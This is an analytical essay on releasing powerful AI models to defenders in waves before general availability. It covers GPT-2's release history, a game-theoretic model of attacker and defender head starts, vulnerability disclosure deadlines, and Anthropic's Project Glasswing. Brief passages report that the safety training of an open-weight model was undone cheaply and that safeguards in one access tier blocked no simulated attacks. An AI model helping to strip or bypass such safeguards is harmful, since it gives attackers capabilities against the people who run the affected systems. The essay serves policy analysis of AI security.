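# Staged rollout of powerful AI across institutions and allied countries: the case for it and its weaknesses

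## What staged rollout is and what the case for it assumes

Staged rollout means releasing an artificial intelligence (AI) capability to successive groups of users, called waves, each larger than the last. The first wave consists of users outside the developer, typically a few companies, public agencies or research teams. Later waves add more organisations, sometimes in allied countries, and the process normally ends in general availability, when anyone may use the model, usually as a paid service.

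OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in stages in June 2026. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government asked for this arrangement and had to clear customers before they could use the model. Quartz (2026) reported a first group of 20 partners, with wider access planned for the following weeks. OpenAI's rival Anthropic had already begun Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American technology firms early access to a model that finds flaws in software.

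Staged rollout sits between rapid release and an embargo. In a rapid release, the developer makes a model available to everyone at once, as soon as it judges the model ready. In an embargo, the developer withholds the model from everyone outside the organization. The usual justification for staging is differential access, which means deciding who may use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. In computer security, defenders find and repair flaws, while attackers use them to break in.

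The first wave gets a head start, a period when it has a capability that attackers and rivals lack. This head start can't be longer than the imitation lag, which is the time from a capability's first appearance until other developers match it or thieves obtain it. Suppose a developer keeps a finished model in-house for four weeks before giving the first wave access, and a rival matches the model twenty weeks after it was finished. The head start is then at most sixteen weeks, and it may be shorter if the developer opens the model to everyone sooner.

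Developers can make a model generally available without giving attackers its full capability, because they can use training, filters and monitoring as safeguards to stop it from helping with dangerous requests. But safeguards have trouble judging a user's intent. A request to find the vulnerabilities in a piece of code may come from its owner or from someone planning to attack it, a difficulty that OpenAI raised when it launched a pilot programme for security users. This is the reason for vetted access, in which developers check who users are and why they want a model before letting them use it, or a version with fewer safeguards. Such checks are ineffective for an open-weight model, because anyone can download its internal parameters (the numbers that are set in training and determine what the model does) and nobody can later withdraw access.

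Staging deliberately creates an access gap between those allowed to use a capability and those not allowed. The adoption gap is between those who use a capability effectively and those who do not, whether or not they are allowed to. For example, a hospital that is allowed to buy a model on the day of general availability, but employs nobody who can check the hospital's systems with it, faces an adoption gap but no access gap.

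### Four practices that resemble it

In OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), "staged release" meant "the gradual release of a family of models over time", which describes when models are released but not who gets them. At least four other practices now have similar names.

A developer can release small improvements in capability often and to everyone, which limits the size of each step but not who gets access. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 this way, publishing a small version in February 2019 and a larger one in May, each free for anyone to download.

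Opening a model by degrees is a different practice, in which the developer first publishes a paper, then offers a hosted service, and then perhaps posts the weights (the model's parameters). Each step gives people access to more of the system, though the audience may be the general public from the start. Solaiman recounted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that OpenAI first ran its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted service and seven months later moved to an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software call the model.

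Some developers release one model in versions with different safeguards. Tech Brew's *Calculated risks* (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of its flagship model with fewer guardrails, to vetted security vendors and researchers. This practice differs from staged rollout because the developer need not ever release the less restricted version to the public. The two overlap if the developer extends access to that version in planned steps towards everyone.

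Legislators also phase in laws. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, its bans on certain uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. These obligations apply to developers whatever release schedule they have chosen.

### The history: GPT-2, structured access and the gradient of release

The ideas behind present practice date from 2019 to 2023 and were developed around systems that are now considered weak and are cheap to train. GPT-2, the best-known early case, predicted the next word of a text and could continue a prompt for a page or so. By 2024 anyone could train a similar model from scratch for about $20 (Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024). In 2019 its fluency was new, and OpenAI feared it could be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse and fake posts on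 social media, and mass-produced spam and phishing. OpenAI withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and then released four sizes of the model over nine months.

| 2019 | Version made public | Who had the full 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI only |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI and selected partners |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI and selected partners |
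| November | 1.5 billion | Everyone |

The full model went through a staged rollout, from developer to partners to everyone. Meanwhile, the public received increasingly capable models in steps, which is not staged rollout in the sense defined above. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) states that the intervals between releases were meant to allow time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

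By August OpenAI had named four partners. Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at misuse by extremists. The University of Oregon built tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect GPT-2's output after someone had trained the model further on specialised text. Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. Middlebury showed that further training could make the model produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

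OpenAI released the full model in November partly on the basis of such results. Readers gave it a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version already public, so OpenAI saw little added danger in releasing it. Its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought a working system would need to reach 99.9% or more. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", only some talk of spam and phishing. That finding is hard to interpret, because the model may have been harmless, the delay may have helped prevent misuse, or misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat.

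OpenAI had said in February that some researchers could reproduce its work, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Several chose not to release their models in full. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the large versions of their own model, Grover. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built a replica but decided against publishing it. Leahy's *Addendum*, a note on the model's quality, says one reason was that even an imperfect copy could save someone else computing time on a better one. Two master's students at Brown University instead posted the weights of their replica before OpenAI released the original. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues' *OpenGPT-2* reports that the students replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter model with no earlier experience of language modelling, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They reasoned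 that many others could do the same, and that large language models were the best available means of detecting machine-written text. Because OpenAI had also withheld the training data, the students made a public substitute, which was downloaded about 1.2 million times in a single month of 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

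Opinions of the episode still differ. According to Fortune (2025), a later OpenAI post treated the fears of misuse as overblown. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, who had worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting its history. Jack Clark, another member of the original team, has compared the decision to timing a financial market, where one can be right about what is coming but wrong about when.

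The next idea, structured access, was to let people use a model without possessing it. In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane observed that a trained model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that they can apply. Under structured access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and imposes two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the model, and controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing the use controls or building a copy without them. Shevlane argued that withholding pieces of information works badly by comparison, because when a technology has both good and bad uses, no amount of information enables only the good ones. For example, Microsoft researchers once published a chatbot without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either could not run it at all or found a substitute for the code online and had full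 use of it. By this standard, the release of GPT-2 was selective disclosure, while its successor GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an API, was an early example of structured access. Developers still build on the idea. OpenAI's limits on the advanced hacking features of its model Astra, reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), are use controls in this sense.

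Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's 2019 report, then set out the options as a gradient with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code. More open releases make a system easier for outsiders to audit and study but make misuse harder for the developer to control, while more closed releases concentrate power in a few large companies. Solaiman reviewed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers had become more closed since GPT-2, especially large companies with powerful models. The gradient orders releases mainly by how much of a system outsiders receive, and "staged" fits awkwardly on it because a staged release may move through several of the other levels over time. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) distinguishes how capable a system may become from who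 may obtain a given capability and on what terms. Staged rollout specifies who may obtain a capability and when.

### The analogy with software updates

Software engineers also release in stages, for reasons that seem at first to apply to powerful AI. They send an update to, say, 1% of machines and watch for crashes and complaints. If the rates of both look normal, they send the update to 10% of machines and then to all of them. If not, they restore the old version on the few affected machines, and the fault never reaches the rest.

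The analogy fails at the restoring step, because nobody can roll back a leaked capability the way an engineer rolls back a faulty update. As Shevlane pointed out, people who share information cannot take it back, and the recipients may pass it on. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. Once weights leak, the developer cannot monitor the copies, limit their use or repair their safeguards. People with copies may also remove the safeguards. Toh and Jain cite research in which people undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model for less than $200 of computing. With a hosted model, the developer can cut off a user who turns out to be hostile, but that user keeps any attack code the model has already written.

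The first users of an AI system are also less representative than the first machines to get a software update. Engineers can choose the first one per cent of machines to resemble the rest, so a fault there predicts a fault everywhere. An AI developer chooses its first users because they are unusually trustworthy or skilled, so their experience will reveal much about errors and useful applications but little about what a fraudster would try. Delay can also do more harm with AI, because a company that waits for a capability may face competitors or attackers who already have it, while a computer that waits a week for a routine update is usually no worse off.

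### The five premises

An argument for staging therefore has to rest on more than ordinary caution about new products. If early access produces nothing useful to others, or produces useful results too late, staging only delays access. Staging also does harm of its own if the people who select early users do so corruptly, or if they never widen access as promised. The case for staging requires all five of the following assumptions to be at least roughly true.

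1. **The first wave turns early access into protection or knowledge that helps others.** A firm that repairs only its own private systems has protected itself. Outsiders gain when it maintains software they use, or publishes what it has learned. GPT-2's partners met this condition modestly, with measurements that anyone could read but no working defence. The 2026 evidence on protection is stronger: Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that firms with early access through Glasswing more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it.

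2. **It does so before attackers and rivals have the capability.** The useful work has to fit inside the head start. In the game-theoretic model of *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), the defender's welfare depends on the gap between the two sides' AI capabilities, whatever the absolute level, so early access that opens no gap protects nobody. The GPT-2 partners had the full model from May 2019, and the Brown replica appeared before November. That was long enough for studies of the problem and too short for anyone to build a detector of the accuracy OpenAI wanted.

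3. **Whoever picks the waves picks well and does not abuse the power.** Picking well means finding the users who can protect the most people, who may not be the largest customers. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observed that the developers now decide which security firms get the most advanced tools, and that selective access is also a way for them to make money. With GPT-5.6 Sol the US government had a say. An older proposal, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), would give the choice to a neutral "staged release board", partly because testers who depend on a developer for early access may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

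4. **Access then widens, and those waiting have reason to believe it will.** The belief matters separately from the fact. A government or company that expects permanent exclusion has a motive to build, buy or steal an equivalent, which shortens the imitation lag and with it the head start. OpenAI's conduct in 2019 counts in favour of this premise. It promised in February to discuss its strategy again in six months, did so in August, and published the full model in November. But little money or military advantage hung on GPT-2, and a promise costs more to keep when the thing withheld is valuable.

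5. **The harm to those who wait, with the benefits delayed, is smaller than the harm avoided.** Both sides of this comparison take rapid release as the baseline. If a rival will offer an equal model to everyone in two months, staging can avert only the harm that early defence prevents, plus whatever misuse would have occurred in those two months. On the other side stand the lost uses of the model and the exposure of everyone outside the first wave, including defenders whom nobody selected. Quartz quoted OpenAI's complaint that the government's process for GPT-5.6 "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders", among others. For GPT-2 both quantities were probably small. For a model that can find serious flaws in widely used software, either could be large, and they fall on different people: a hospital outside the first wave benefits if a supplier uses the model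 to repair its software, and remains exposed wherever its own systems have flaws that no early user has reason to look for.

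## Why a head start could favour defenders: a worked model

A fix for a flaw in a hospital's software protects the hospital only if it arrives before an attacker does. Security researchers have long tried to make this happen through coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) privately and publishes the details only after a fixed period. The vendor uses that time to write a patch, an update that removes the flaw.

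### The 90-day norm and why AI weakens it

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, popularised giving vendors 90 days to patch a flaw before its details are published. Under its *90+30 policy*, which applied from 2021 until November 2026, the team published details 30 days after the vendor released a patch, so that users had time to install it. A patch on day 47 meant publication on day 77. If there was no patch by day 90, the team usually published anyway.

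Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, gave the economic reasoning for such a deadline. In their model, a coordinator sets the protected period, and the vendor responds by choosing when to ship the patch. Immediate publication would help attackers while users had no protection, but indefinite secrecy would leave the vendor with little reason to hurry, since its customers bear much of the loss from an attack. The best deadline therefore lies between the two, giving the vendor enough time to finish the patch without letting it put off the work.

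A deadline of this kind protects users only if certain conditions hold, and *The Oracle's Gambit* lists three. Attackers must not already know of the flaw. The vendor must finish the patch before anyone else finds the flaw. Attackers must also take longer to derive an exploit (working attack code) from the patch than users take to install the patch.

AI has weakened all three. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are now reported to its developers more than once. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how security analyst Himanshu Anand reported a flaw that let customers of an online shop pay nothing, and learned that ten other people had reported it within six weeks. Anand also used a language model to turn published patches for React,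 a popular web framework, into a working exploit in half an hour, which used to take experienced engineers days. In another case, a researcher and Linux distributors agreed to keep a flaw secret for five days, but other people published the same class of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

These are anecdotes, but the organisations that run disclosure programmes have changed their rules for the same reasons. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would immediately drop the extra 30 days of secrecy after a patch, and would cut its 90-day disclosure period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The team now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, and it treats the time from patch to exploit as roughly zero. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*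 (2026) cuts the company's disclosure period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, and cites a rising rate of rediscovery. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before it shares full technical details, so the two organisations disagree about whether secrecy is useful once a patch is out.

Shorter deadlines also have drawbacks. Vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden change would expose flaws they had not yet fixed, and that some might stop trying to meet a deadline they knew they would miss. Bagnall adds that quick exploits make it more important for everyone to patch at the same time, which takes coordination.

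Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019) helps to explain why keeping software flaws secret is becoming less useful. It models a game between vendors, users and a hacker, in which disclosure can be the best policy only when the hacker can search for new flaws with little effort. Disclosure helps a hacker who would have found the flaw anyway much less than one who would have struggled to find it, and it tells users that they need to update. As AI makes the search easier, secrecy protects defenders for less and less time.

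*The Oracle's Gambit*, by Landolt, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, starts from this point. Even if defenders can no longer count on knowing about a flaw first, they could have a better model than attackers for a while, provided the developer gives it to them first.

### The lab, the defender and the attacker

The game has three players. A lab that has finished a new model decides how to release it, and a defender and an attacker then compete over software flaws. The lab chooses a window, W, the number of rounds during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. Each round represents a week, and the game lasts 48 rounds.

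| Lab's choice | Defender's model | Attacker's model | Rounds of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release (W = 0) | New | New | 0 |
| Pre-release (W from 1 to 48) | New | Previous for W rounds, then new | W |
| Embargo | Previous | Previous | 48 |

Public release here is what this subject otherwise calls rapid release, and pre-release is a staged rollout with a single wave before general availability.

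The game starts with one, two or three flaws that neither the defender nor the attacker has found. In each round, each player takes one action on one flaw, and the action succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's current AI model. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack in every remaining round. The defender has to find the same flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. Shipping always succeeds, but the patch protects only the machines whose owners install it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also derive an exploit by comparing the old and new versions of the program, even if it has not found the flaw on its own.

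A strike does one unit of damage if nobody has installed the patch, and proportionally less as installation spreads. Landolt and his co-authors base the speed of installation on a published finding that software firms take about 63 days on average to fix a flaw. That is nine rounds, so they let coverage grow by a ninth each round until it is complete.

They then make two simplifying assumptions: each side can see how far the other has got, and whatever the defender loses the attacker gains. With these the game has a single value, which they find by starting at the last round and working backwards, computing each side's best play at every step. Defender welfare is that value minus a small charge for each action the defender takes. It is always negative, because it adds up losses. The lab tries every possible window and picks the one with the highest payoff:

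U(W) = u(W) − c × ℓ(W)

Here u(W) is defender welfare, c is the loss from one round's delay, and ℓ(W) is the number of rounds of delay, shown in the last column of the table. Landolt and his co-authors set c at 0.05 units of damage, so the lab loses 1.2 units with a window of 24 rounds.

### Who finishes first

The success rates differ by model. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to the partners in Project Glasswing, the estimated chance per round is 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing one. An action that succeeds with probability p each round takes 1/p rounds on average, so the average length of each side's path is the sum of these reciprocals. With both sides on Mythos Preview:

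- attacker: 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 rounds to a working exploit
- defender: 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 + 1 ≈ 10.2 rounds to a shipped patch

The last 1 is the round it takes to ship the patch. On average, the attacker is ready about three weeks before the vendor ships the patch. Suppose instead the attacker has only Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model, whose rates are 0.22 for finding a flaw and 0.14 for writing an exploit. The attacker then needs about 11.7 rounds, and the patch ships first.

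*The Oracle's Gambit* does not give these totals. They come from adding up its rates, and they leave out luck and the attacker's shortcut. The same sum for all five models in the study gives less clear-cut results than the usual argument suggests.

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Rounds to exploit | Rounds to shipped patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39.3 | 34.7 |
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 22.6 | 21.0 |
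| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 | 10.2 |

When both sides share an AI model, the attacker now leads because an exploit takes fewer steps than a patch and because models have recently become much better at writing exploits. The usual argument gives only the first reason, but with the two oldest models the patch ships first on average, even though the defender has just as many extra steps. GPT-4o was so poor at writing exploits (0.04 per round) that this step alone took the attacker 25 weeks. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the rate for writing exploits rose more than sixfold, while the rates for writing and testing patches roughly tripled. A future model that improved mainly at testing patches could shrink the attacker's lead.

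A defender who finishes first can still suffer damage, because installation is slow. Suppose that each side takes exactly its average time, rounded to whole weeks, and that the attacker ignores the shortcut. With Mythos Preview on both sides, the attacker strikes from round 7 and the patch ships in round 10. The first three strikes do full damage of 1 unit each, and the strikes of the next nine rounds, which weaken as owners install the patch, add 5 units, for a total of 8. If the attacker is ready only in round 12, two ninths of machines already have the patch and the total is about 3.1. The head start prevents more than half of the damage in this example, and nearly all of the rest falls on machines whose owners have not yet installed the finished patch.

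### Results of the full game

The full game includes luck, the shortcut and the players' choices about which flaw to work on. When both sides move up together from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but defender welfare improves only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22. In this game, rapid release leaves defenders about as well off as before, but they miss the larger gain they would get from a head start. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker stays on Opus 4.6 throughout, defender welfare improves to −9.47 and attack frequency falls to 0.26.

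The lab can get most of that gain without withholding the model for the whole game. With two flaws, the best head start is 24 rounds, or about 168 days. It raises defender welfare by 3.48 units over public release, compared with 3.75 for a permanent head start. After subtracting the penalty for delay, the 24-round head start is 2.28 units better than public release, while the permanent one is only 1.35 units better. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 rounds.

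To test how much the result depends on the estimated rates, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 random sets of rates for each of four successive upgrades and solved the single-flaw game again for each set. Pre-release was the best choice in 80% to 95% of draws, depending on the upgrade. It was most often best for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where it averted 23% of attacks on average and the median pre-release window was 12 rounds. But the benefit was largest for the earliest step, from GPT-4o to o4-mini, where pre-release averted 41% of attacks on average and the median window was 25 rounds.

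In the game, attack success and defender welfare responded most strongly to the rates for testing and writing patches, which suggests that the first wave should give priority to that work. A defender who finds flaws quickly but tests patches slowly still loses the race. Early access programmes, however, tend to advertise the number of flaws they find, such as the 271 that Mozilla found and fixed in its Firefox browser using Mythos Preview.

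### How much rests on the assumptions

The success rates are estimates rather than measurements. Landolt and his co-authors got them by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and to work from benchmark scores, developers' reports and data on how quickly exploits follow patches. The random draws reflect only the disagreement among those five. Because one model played all of them, they could share an error that the draws would not reflect. A fairly small error would matter, because with Opus 4.5 on both sides, attacker and defender finish within a week of each other.

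The researchers also chose the cost of delay. They first looked for the range of costs in which the lab faces a real trade-off, then picked a value inside it. For the Mythos Preview release, some pre-release window remained best at every cost they tried, but its length depended on the cost. A gain of 3.48 units over 24 rounds means that the 24-round window beats public release only if a week's delay costs less than about 0.145 units, roughly a seventh of the damage an attacker does in a week by exploiting one wholly unpatched flaw. The game has no ordinary users, so this one number has to cover everything that programmers, companies and researchers lose by waiting. For that reason, I would not put much weight on "24 weeks".

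The model also assumes that the lab counts the defender's losses as its own. *The Oracle's Gambit* acknowledges that a company that cared about only part of those losses would choose a shorter window than the public would want. The assumption about installation is also optimistic. If coverage grows evenly and is complete after nine weeks, the average wait per machine is about five weeks, but the nine-week figure comes from 63 days that were already an average.

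The game also simplifies by starting with a few flaws and adding no new ones, whereas real programmers add flaws all the time. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that keep arriving and queue for patching, while each unpatched flaw attracts a growing crowd of attackers. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the crowd's growth rate is below both the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and the rate at which the defender clears the queue. In the starting case, the crowd grows at a rate of 0.15, against 0.25 for discovery and 0.20 for patching, and each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. Doubling the AI capability of both sides raises discovery to 0.50 and patching to 1.20, but it also raises the crowd's growth to 0.55. The average then becomes infinite, because the few flaws that stay hidden longest attract enormous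 numbers of attackers.

Equal acceleration can help or hurt defenders in this model, depending on which of the attackers' rates doubles, so the result gives only conditional independent support to the view that it hurts them. Each attacker in the model draws in others until it exploits the flaw and leaves. Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers draw in others but hold the rate at which they exploit the flaw fixed, which is why the crowd's growth rate more than triples. If AI doubled both rates, the growth rate would be 0.30, and their formula would give about 6.6 exploits per flaw, far below the original 34.

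*The Oracle's Gambit* also has only one lab and no thieves, so the attacker stays a generation behind for as long as the lab likes. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops that assumption. Selected defenders finish deploying their protection at an average rate of μ per year, sophisticated attackers obtain an equivalent model elsewhere at a rate of λ per year, and the developer releases the model to everyone after τ years. The chance that the defenders finish before both of the other events is:

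μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat attackers if the window never closes, and the second is the chance that either side finishes before the window closes. Commey's illustrative values are 2.5 for μ and 0.95 for λ, so attackers take a little over a year on average. With those values, a 24-week window succeeds about 58% of the time and a 12-week window about 40%. If attackers instead need three months on average and defenders two years, even a window that never closes succeeds only one time in nine. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how quickly other developers catch up in practice.

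Commey also compares a defender-first window with options the game leaves out, such as releasing an open-weight model with safeguards straight away. Sophisticated attackers can remove the safeguards, but many casual ones will not. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6%, the window in 31.3%, permanent control in 18.3% and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares reflect the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. In Commey's reasoning, withholding a model mostly delays defenders when sophisticated attackers can easily get a substitute and ordinary defenders cannot. Withholding works much better when casual misuse would be severe and substitutes are slow to appear.

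Finally, the game has a single defender, who starts using the new model at once and whose patches reach everyone at the same pace. Some evidence suggests that defenders of this kind can keep up with attackers without a head start. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites contests on 23 test systems in which AI agents defending them patched 54.3% of flaws, while AI attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. Under a stricter standard, which required defenders to keep services running and stop every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. However, the contests did not include the weeks that real owners take to install a patch, and many real organisations have no such agents. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related point that earlier research on what happens when both sides invest more in AI and security shows a benefit to defenders only if they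 do invest.

### Matching capabilities to defenders

A developer who accepts the case for a head start must still decide which capabilities to hold back and which real organisations to treat as the game's single defender. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a scheme for making these decisions. It has three approaches to differential access, with a gradual transition between them as a model's computer security capabilities grow.

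| Approach | Capability it suits | Who gets access | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Modest, such as open-weight models already offer | Everyone, with extra help for some defenders | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage access | Medium to high risk | Vetted users, in tiers | Slow and complex to run |
| Deny by default | Could give a criminal group the abilities of a state | A few chosen defenders, under close monitoring | Most defenders go without |

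To choose among these approaches, a developer first tests the model in several areas, such as finding flaws or evading detection, and grades each from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's overall grade is its highest in any area, though safeguards can lower the level a given user receives. The developer then sets a specific goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source libraries, and lists the organisations that could achieve it. It rates them on maturity, meaning their ability to adopt the model and keep it secure, and on criticality, meaning how much others depend on them. The developer considers all of these together, and the Institute sets no fixed score for moving from one approach to the next.

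Under managed access, the maker of a major operating system might get the full model with minimal safeguards. A vetted security researcher might get a version that can write an exploit to demonstrate a flaw but cannot plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else would get the model with its ordinary safeguards. The Institute would give priority to organisations that are both mature and critical, such as operating-system makers and cloud providers, and to critical organisations with little expertise, such as many energy and water companies. The latter would need help to use the model at all. Skilled researchers whose work protects others would come next.

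The Institute would deny access by default to, for example, a system that finds and exploits flaws so quickly that the present disclosure process becomes obsolete. Project Zero's new deadlines suggest that current models have come close to that point. But the scheme uses a model's capability as a stand-in for its risk. Commey objects to rules of this type because two equally capable models can call for different treatment if attackers can get a substitute for only one of them. The scheme partly allows for this, since it favours promoting access once open-weight models match the capability. A model could therefore move from denial by default to promoted access without changing. The Institute expects developers to reassess access continually and to admit more defenders as they repair existing flaws, but it gives no timetable.

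## What staged release to defenders has achieved

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, came close to what the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy calls denial by default. Anthropic let a few dozen chosen organisations, but not the public, use Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws. The project is the best test so far of the first premise, that early access for a few ends up helping others. By November the programme had found more than 100,000 flaws, but far fewer patches had been confirmed, and nobody knew how many machines those patches had reached.

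### Two waves, then three tiers

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Members were to scan their own code and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days, and did so after 45.

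At first, members could not share their findings outside the programme, which made it hard for them to help anyone else. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed the terms in May to let members share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the second wave, which began on 2 June with about 150 new organisations from more than 15 countries. Many were in power, water, healthcare and communications, sectors with few members in the first wave. For most members, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model. Anthropic would not name the newcomers, but Reuters's *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) cites a spokesperson as saying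 that they included government organisations. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among the newcomers.

In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, far more than Glasswing's two hundred members. On 6 October it stopped adding waves of members and merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously offered vetted security staff its weaker models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

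| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming and ranking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

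Glasswing's members moved into the top tier. Everyone else can now apply without waiting for Anthropic to pick them, and a municipal water company or a lone researcher may get an answer within days. But the lowest tier lacks much of what the first wave had. Anthropic tested the boundaries on simulated multi-stage attacks, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The safeguards stopped 46 of 50 attempts under Defense Access and none under Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. The public can buy models such as Claude Fable 5.1, whose safeguards block most security work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

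### How large the jump in capability was

Early access to Mythos Preview was more useful the further the model was ahead of those anyone could buy. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, maintains two simulations of multistep cyberattacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but said it was unclear how much the model improved on finding them in practice.

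Mozilla's experience suggests a large gain in finding flaws too. Its engineers fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as they had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. But the comparison is between different releases and does not adjust for how hard Mozilla searched each time. Anthropic itself accepts that public models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the subtlest ones. The estimates in *The Oracle's Gambit* also rise more steeply for writing exploits than for finding flaws.

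If Epoch is right, keeping the model from attackers may have mattered more than giving it to defenders. A firm that wanted to search its own code for flaws in April could have made a good start with a model already on sale. Defenders do use exploits, but mainly to prove that a flaw is real and serious.

### From found to fixed

By 22 May the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most had found hundreds each, and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. A later survey put the partners' total for April to July at 129,000 or more verified flaws, over 33,000 of them high or critical. Todd notes that this total covers only some of the partners, fewer than half of which disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

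The repairs that partners make to their own software are the most important part of the record and the hardest for outsiders to check. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that nobody outside a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco can see what it finds and quietly fixes. Still, there are signs of extensive repair. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Mozilla fixed every flaw it counted. Firefox users benefited from Mozilla's fixes without having any access themselves, as the first premise requires.

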